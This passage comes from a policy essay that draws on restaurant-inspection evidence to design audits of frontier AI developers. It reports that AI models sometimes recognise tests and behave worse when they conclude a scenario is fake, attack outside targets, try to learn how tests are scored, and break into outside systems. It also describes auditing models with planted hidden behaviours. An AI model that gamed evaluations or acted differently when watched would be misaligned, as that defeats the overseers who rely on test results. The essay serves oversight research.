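The direction of bias is also harder to judge in an AI test than in a restaurant inspection. A forewarned kitchen will look cleaner than usual, while a model might behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell whether the model attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake. If so, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute also noted that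 in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had broken the rules after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real is not very reassuring.

More realistic tests should make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times their rates in real use. Replaying is harder when a model works with files and other software, because the tester has to imitate whatever the model would find there. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used it to replay 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work, which was done by several models.

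Awareness of being tested did not seem to explain the main result. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, the difference was about 57 percent. This check is useful, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

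AI agents have also sometimes tried to find out how a test was scored, which can make a good score meaningless even if the test is realistic.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can give a misleading picture without falsifying anything by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covered.

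Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score raises scores even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If ten identical models have normally distributed scores, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its contests, so luck of that size could easily change the ranking. The researchers also entered their own versions on the real site and found that identical or nearly identical models could gain an advantage.

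Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not safety. But a developer could also pick its best result on safety tests, by trying several versions, prompts or graders and reporting only the most favourable combination. New York restaurants benefit from luck in a similar way when they get a second inspection after missing an A, but the city keeps both scores on record.

Most AI tests have no such record. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information. Nobody knows how often developers soften or withhold results, because the original results aren't public.

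OpenAI has published some unfavourable findings, including the institute's 60 attacks. It also keeps a log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, which shows, for example, that six days after publication it removed a chart comparing two measures of metagaming, to reduce confusion. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary system for disclosing worrying behaviour, and released six reports covering the previous six months. Outsiders can learn from those six cases, but they can't tell how many others OpenAI considered and left out.

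## Which features of restaurant inspection would work for AI developers

The features of restaurant inspection that would carry over best to AI developers are a health code that the owner did not write, an inspector the owner can't dismiss, unannounced visits, and the power to close a kitchen. Letter grades are less promising because they rely on many similar businesses competing for customers who would suffer the harm themselves. Nobody has run a controlled test of these features on AI developers, so the case for each depends on whether the conditions that made it work elsewhere also hold for AI.

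### A standard from outside the company

A New York inspector can hold every kitchen to the same temperature for hot food because scientists know how bacteria grow. Brundage and colleagues point out that food safety has had more than a century of research, while the science of AI safety is still developing rapidly. Even with that research, Tennessee's inspectors most often cited things like floors and ceilings, which have little to do with illness. AI regulators know much less about which test results come before serious harm. The systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

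A detailed technical code would therefore be premature, but some requirements don't depend on the missing science. A regulator could require every developer to record all its safety tests, including those with bad results, and to prove that the model it tested is the one it released. Checking that a test log is complete takes some expertise, but much less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe.

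Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for dangerous capabilities in which governments set a limit on risk and private bodies work out the cheapest way for developers to stay below it. Developers could then no longer choose their own limits. But someone would still have to measure the risk well enough to tell whether a model is below the limit, and for many risks nobody can do that yet.

The list of requirements should be short. Ho cites research by John and Valerie Braithwaite, who found that professional raters could reliably judge the quality of nursing home care with a limited number of criteria, but not with the many specific American regulations. The requirements should also expire on a set date unless legislators renew them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective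 policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Having few requirements and letting them expire would limit the damage from an early mistake.

### An auditor the developer cannot replace

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more honestly when factories did not choose or pay them. The experiment needed money from outside the factories, people to repeat the auditors' measurements, and enough qualified auditors to assign at random. A levy on a few very rich companies could easily fund AI audits. Qualified people are harder to find, and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit.

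The small number of clients also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm whose only work was auditing five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20 percent of its income from each. Such a firm can't become independent by spreading its work across developers, so it matters more that no developer can end the firm's contract.

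Voluntary agreements don't provide this protection. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Under the agreement, the companies hire their own auditors, and the audits have no deadline.

Public officials often do the auditing in other dangerous industries. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, and a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI meets all four conditions. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take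 part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, and that private firms carry out governance and security audits under public oversight.

Their study describes who audits each industry but not how well the audits work, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But aviation illustrates the risk of letting a company inspect itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, the American regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

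A government could keep a list of approved auditors, assign one to each developer for several years, and pay the auditors from the levy. Its own staff could test for the most dangerous capabilities. Someone would need to check the government testers' work too, because the inspectors who gave borderline restaurants an A were public employees.

### Access without an appointment

In Maricopa County, inspectors found about half as many testable violations when kitchens knew the time of the inspection. Surprise matters because staff can clean a kitchen in an hour. A developer can't retrain a model that quickly, so auditors would gain little by testing the model without warning. They would gain more by arriving unannounced to check the company's practices, such as whether staff follow the security rules and whether the software that monitors AI agents is switched on.

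Auditors could also stay on site. Brundage and colleagues note that American regulators use embedded inspectors at nuclear plants and at the largest financial institutions. An embedded auditor sees ordinary days as well as days the developer has prepared for. However, Los Angeles inspectors tended to give a restaurant higher grades the longer they had been visiting it, so embedded auditors would need to rotate.

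Permanent access to a developer's records would allow small random checks, similar to Ho's idea of measuring the temperature of three randomly chosen foods. Suppose a company has misreported 5 percent of its safety tests. The chance that a random sample of 60 tests includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95 percent.

An auditor who samples a company's records would still have to recognise misreporting, and the sample can't include tests the company never recorded. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for a developer's computing power as a partial solution, since a large hidden training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. They also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as standards for financial auditors already allow. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could do better by refusing than by cooperating.

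### Repeated tests and second opinions

King County averaged four inspections to make its ratings steadier, because each inspection reflected the kitchen's condition on only one day. Testers can easily get a similar benefit by running the same test on a model many times, which averages out the randomness in its answers. But repetition can't fix a badly worded test or reveal what an auditor overlooks, so a second team also needs to examine the model independently.

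Two teams can also estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests it finds about 40 percent of all flaws. If its eight flaws are 40 percent of the total, the model has about 20. The two teams have found 14 of them, so both missed about six. The true total is probably higher than 20, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

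The shortage of experts is probably a more serious obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at Level 1 of their scale and might cost $1 million or more at Level 2. Two $1 million audits a year would cost less than 0.4 percent of the revenue of any company that must have an audit under the Illinois law. Because experts are scarce, a regulator could use two full teams for the most dangerous capabilities and repeat only a random sample of other tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

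### Findings instead of a letter

A letter grade suits a diner who has to choose quickly among dozens of restaurants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a buyer has time to read a short summary of each audit, and a letter saves little effort. A letter also hides a lot, since a company that protects its models well against theft but tests them poorly for deception could get the same grade as one that does the reverse.

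Ho points out that the right kind of grade depends on its purpose. San Diego gave nearly every restaurant an A, so its grades were useless for comparing ordinary restaurants, but a B clearly signaled a problem. New York's grades varied more, which gave more owners a reason to improve. For catastrophic AI risks, finding the one dangerous model matters more than ranking the rest, so a rare, well-supported warning would be more useful than a scale from A to F. Auditors would have to be willing to give such a warning, though, and San Diego's inspectors seem to have avoided giving Bs.

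If a government must decide whether a company may release a model, the decision is some kind of pass or fail, and auditors may be lenient with borderline results. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it, and note that different bodies can do each part. An auditor could report the results and their margins of error, and an official could decide whether to allow the release. The auditor would then have less reason to round a result up, particularly if the official did not announce in advance exactly how much each result would count.

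### Who could act on the findings

Restaurant grades affected sales because the customers who read them were also the ones who might get ill. Few chatbot users would expect to be victims of a catastrophe the chatbot caused, so other audiences for audit results matter more.

| Who might act | What they control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Which AI product they use | Most of the harm may fall on other people |
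| Businesses and government buyers | Contracts and their terms | Some developers may sell little to them |
| Insurers | Whether to offer cover, and its price | Catastrophes have no history of claims |
| Investors | Funding and votes | A faster release may be more profitable |
| Regulators | Fines, orders and access to the market | They need the full report and staff who understand it |

Large buyers are the closest equivalent to diners, because they choose between suppliers and suffer some of the damage when a product fails. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Kellogg had an incentive to check its peanut supplier but relied on the supplier's own auditor, which shows that an incentive is not enough. Buyers of AI should at least receive the findings directly from the auditor.

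Insurers could reward good audits with lower premiums, but some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more likely to help with the everyday risks of using AI than with the much less certain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers are therefore unlikely to restrain the most dangerous projects.

Regulators are the most important audience for audit findings about catastrophic risks, since nobody else can order a company to act. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. For catastrophic risks, there is a strong case for always giving regulators the full report.

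Ordinary users could still benefit indirectly. If developers had to publish audit findings in a standard format, journalists and researchers could present them in a useful form, as Yelp did with hygiene scores.

### Incident reports

King County confirmed more outbreaks after it put up window signs with a link for reporting illness, though contaminated shellfish may explain the increase. Complaints are useful in food safety because diners know they are ill and often suspect a particular meal. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, the victim may not know that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. Developers are more likely to know because they can keep records of what their models do, so most of the duty to report has to fall on them.

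Governments have started to require AI developers to report incidents. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

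The reports should include near misses. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where near misses are often early signs of disaster. For AI, a near miss could be an agent that gets out of its test environment but does no damage. If developers report only serious harm, regulators will have few cases to learn from, and people will already have been hurt in each one.

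Regulators also need to avoid penalising companies for reporting problems honestly. A developer that monitors its models closely will report more problems than a careless one, just as health departments with central complaint databases reported more outbreaks. Auditors could check each company's reports against a sample of its internal records, and regulators could penalise any omissions.

Employees may know about incidents that auditors never hear about. In surveys at Boeing, 29 percent of the staff who acted for the regulator feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and suggest rewards for those who reveal that a company has misled its auditors.

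### Power to stop a release

Health departments use minimum standards, not grades, to deal with the most dangerous kitchens. Ho and Elias explain that King County lets a food business open only if it meets a minimum standard, and that participants in public meetings wanted the rating to show how far a business exceeded that minimum. A public rating for AI developers without a minimum standard would leave the worst cases to customers' judgement.

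Closing a kitchen is a practical remedy because the hazard is usually easy to identify, the owner knows how to fix it, and the restaurant can reopen once it passes another inspection. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it is much less clear what it would then have to do to make the model safe. Hospitals or software firms might also already depend on the model.

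Regulators need options between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown. They could delay a release, limit it to approved customers, remove a risky tool such as internet access, or make the company return to an earlier version. If a company plans to let anyone download a model's weights, the regulator has to act before release.

Stein and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to specific actions for specific audit results. This would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, so the commitments would need legal force. The regulator must also be willing to use its powers, since the factories that cut their pollution in Gujarat were mainly those facing serious penalties.

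### Where restaurants are a poor guide

King County inspects about 11,000 food businesses, which would give researchers 55,000 business-years of records in five years. Five AI developers would give them 25 developer-years over the same period, so regulators would have to check individual audits by repeating parts of them.

Having so few companies also helps, because officials can examine each one in depth. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. Even one hundred would mean twenty for each of five developers, whereas a New York restaurant inspector covers more than a hundred businesses. But officials who work so closely with one company may come to see things its way or hope for a job there.

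An AI model can also harm people who aren't the developer's customers. A restaurant that makes its customers ill may lose them, so it has some reason to be careful even without inspections. But if criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients may never have used the model. The developer's customers may have no complaint, so market pressure will be weakest for the most serious risks.

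Careful AI developers have some reason to want their rivals audited, because a disaster at one developer could damage them all. Brundage and colleagues describe how consumers distrusted Chinese milk products in general for at least a decade after a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008. OpenAI has endorsed a proposal to make outside safety reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, though it may have had other reasons.

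AI products also change in ways that are hard to see from outside. A company may keep a model's weights the same but give it a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might study a well-controlled public chatbot and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. An audit report should therefore list the versions, tools and safeguards it covers, and auditors should confirm that customers are getting the same ones. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should make an audit out of date.

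Restaurant inspectors usually judge a business that is already open, while a pre-deployment audit feeds into a single decision to release or wait. When few products are dangerous, even a good test produces many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are too dangerous to release, and that an audit fails 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It would fail 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only

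45 / (45 + 95) = 32 percent

of the failures would be correct. Holding back two safe models for every dangerous one could be worthwhile if the danger is grave and the delay is short. But it would make more sense to treat a failed audit as grounds for a second, more thorough examination than as a final verdict.

An audit at release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company may use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it. Regulators should therefore also require an audit before a company makes heavy internal use of a new model.

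A health department can publish almost everything it finds because details of hygiene violations don't help anyone attack a restaurant. But a detailed account of how auditors got past an AI model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Brundage and colleagues compare this to arms control, where a country often has good reason to keep secret the information that would prove it is keeping its promises.

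Cybersecurity firms hire testers to break into their systems, then fix the weaknesses privately and publish some of the findings later. AI auditors could immediately publish how serious a weakness is and when the company must fix it, and release the technical details after the repair. Some weaknesses may be impossible to fix, and their details might have to stay secret. The regulator should still see them, because otherwise a company could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

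### Why incident counts can't settle the question

It would take decades to find out whether audits make serious incidents rarer, because there are so few frontier AI developers.

Suppose there are five developers and, without audits, serious incidents happen independently at an average rate of one per ten developer-years. Over five years, there would be 25 / 10 = 2.5 incidents on average, or 1.25 if audits halved the rate. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of no incidents would be e^−2.5, or 8 percent, without audits and e^−1.25, or 29 percent, with them. The table shows the chance of each possible number of incidents.

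| Serious incidents in five years | If audits do nothing | If audits halve the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 29% |
| 1 | 21% | 36% |
| 2 | 26% | 22% |
| 3 | 21% | 9% |
| 4 or more | 24% | 4% |

Even five years without an incident would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, because that would happen 8 percent of the time if audits had no effect. A government would learn almost nothing from two incidents, which would be about equally likely whether audits had halved the rate or had no effect. Four or more would suggest that audits were not working, but could still happen if they had halved the rate.

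A government would need roughly 200 developer-years of data, or 40 years with five developers, to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting such a large improvement. Even that estimate assumes that the government knew the original rate exactly and that nothing else changed. But models become more capable every few months, so the underlying risk would not stay the same for even five years.

Near misses are more common and would give an answer sooner. If each developer had two a year, five developers would have 50 in five years, and a fall to 25 would be very unlikely by chance. But audits would probably lead developers to find and report more of their near misses. A count that stayed at 50 could mean that audits had made no difference, or that developers were having half as many near misses and reporting twice as large a share of them.

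### Planting known flaws

A regulator can learn much sooner whether auditors can find problems by giving them models with flaws that researchers planted on purpose and counting how many of the flaws they find. Restaurant researchers rarely had this advantage, because nobody knew the true number of violations in a kitchen.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* for this purpose. It is a collection of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour, so an auditor has to find it another way. The most effective tools used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts.

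Suppose an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted flaws. The estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. This is imprecise, but enough to reject a claim that the auditor catches nearly everything. If the auditor found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent.

Small tests would be less useful for ranking auditors. If one firm found 12 of 20 flaws and another found 16, the gap could be due to chance, because two equally good firms would differ by at least that much about 30 percent of the time.

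The test should also include models without planted flaws, because an auditor who declared every model faulty would find all 20. The auditors shouldn't know which audits are tests, or they may work harder on those than on real ones. Regulators could also plant problems in company records, such as a test log that doesn't match the published result, to see whether auditors compare the two.

A detection rate applies only to flaws like the ones in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors' success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, and more thorough training to resist questioning made them harder to find. Flaws that arise by accident in a frontier model may differ from planted ones, so an auditor who finds 60 percent of planted flaws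 might find a much smaller share of accidental ones.

Finding flaws reduces risk only if developers fix them, so a regulator would also need to record whether the developer fixed each real problem that auditors reported, and have another team test the repair. If auditors find most planted flaws and developers fix most of the real problems auditors report, audits are probably reducing risk, though nobody could measure by how much. If auditors miss most of the planted flaws, nobody should rely on their clean reports.

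### If grades did not reduce illness, are audits useless?

A sceptic could argue that restaurants were nearly ideal for outside checks, because the rules were clear, inspections were routine and everyone could understand the grades. If illness still did not measurably fall, audits of frontier AI, which is much less well understood, seem unlikely to do better.

Most of the disappointing results, however, came from adding ratings or extra visits to existing inspections. Frontier developers have had few compulsory outside checks, so the Californian study of workplace inspections is a better guide. It found fewer injuries at inspected workplaces than at similar uninspected ones.

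Sceptics are right to doubt public ratings, because there is little evidence from restaurants that letter grades would make AI safer.

The workplace result doesn't prove that AI audits will work either. Californian safety inspectors know what a dangerous machine looks like and can fine the owner, while AI auditors may miss the danger or lack the power to act on it. Requiring audits now is reasonable because they cost developers little compared with the harm they might prevent, but only if governments also measure how much auditors find and change the system when it performs badly.

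### Are the two fields too different to compare?

A restaurant makes a few people ill at a time, and its kitchen can't detect that it is being inspected. Someone could reasonably argue that nuclear power or aviation is a better comparison for technology that might cause a catastrophe. Ho's work gives this objection some support, because he warns that the effects of disclosure depend so much on context that findings are hard to apply elsewhere. Even a yellow C, he notes, might affect diners differently from a red one. Before New York introduced letter grades, it gave clean restaurants an award called the Golden Apple, which apparently achieved little.

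Nuclear power and aviation are better guides than restaurants to how much access inspectors need and how seriously companies should treat near misses. But they provide much less evidence on whether a particular kind of inspection works. Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective their nine regimes were. Nuclear accidents, like AI disasters, are also too rare for a count of them to show much about whether inspections work. Restaurants and Indian factories are less similar to AI developers, but researchers were able to inspect them at random, measure the same thing twice and compare the results.

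Some problems also appear in such different industries that AI auditors would probably face them too. In Gujarat, auditors who needed factories' business were too lenient with them. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest at the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before its accounting fraud came to light. Ho and Elias report that patent examiners and nuclear inspectors, like restaurant inspectors, struggle to apply rules consistently.

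The comparison is much weaker for results that depended on thousands of businesses or on customers protecting themselves. It is no help with a model that behaves differently because it detects a test, so researchers will have to study that problem directly on AI models.
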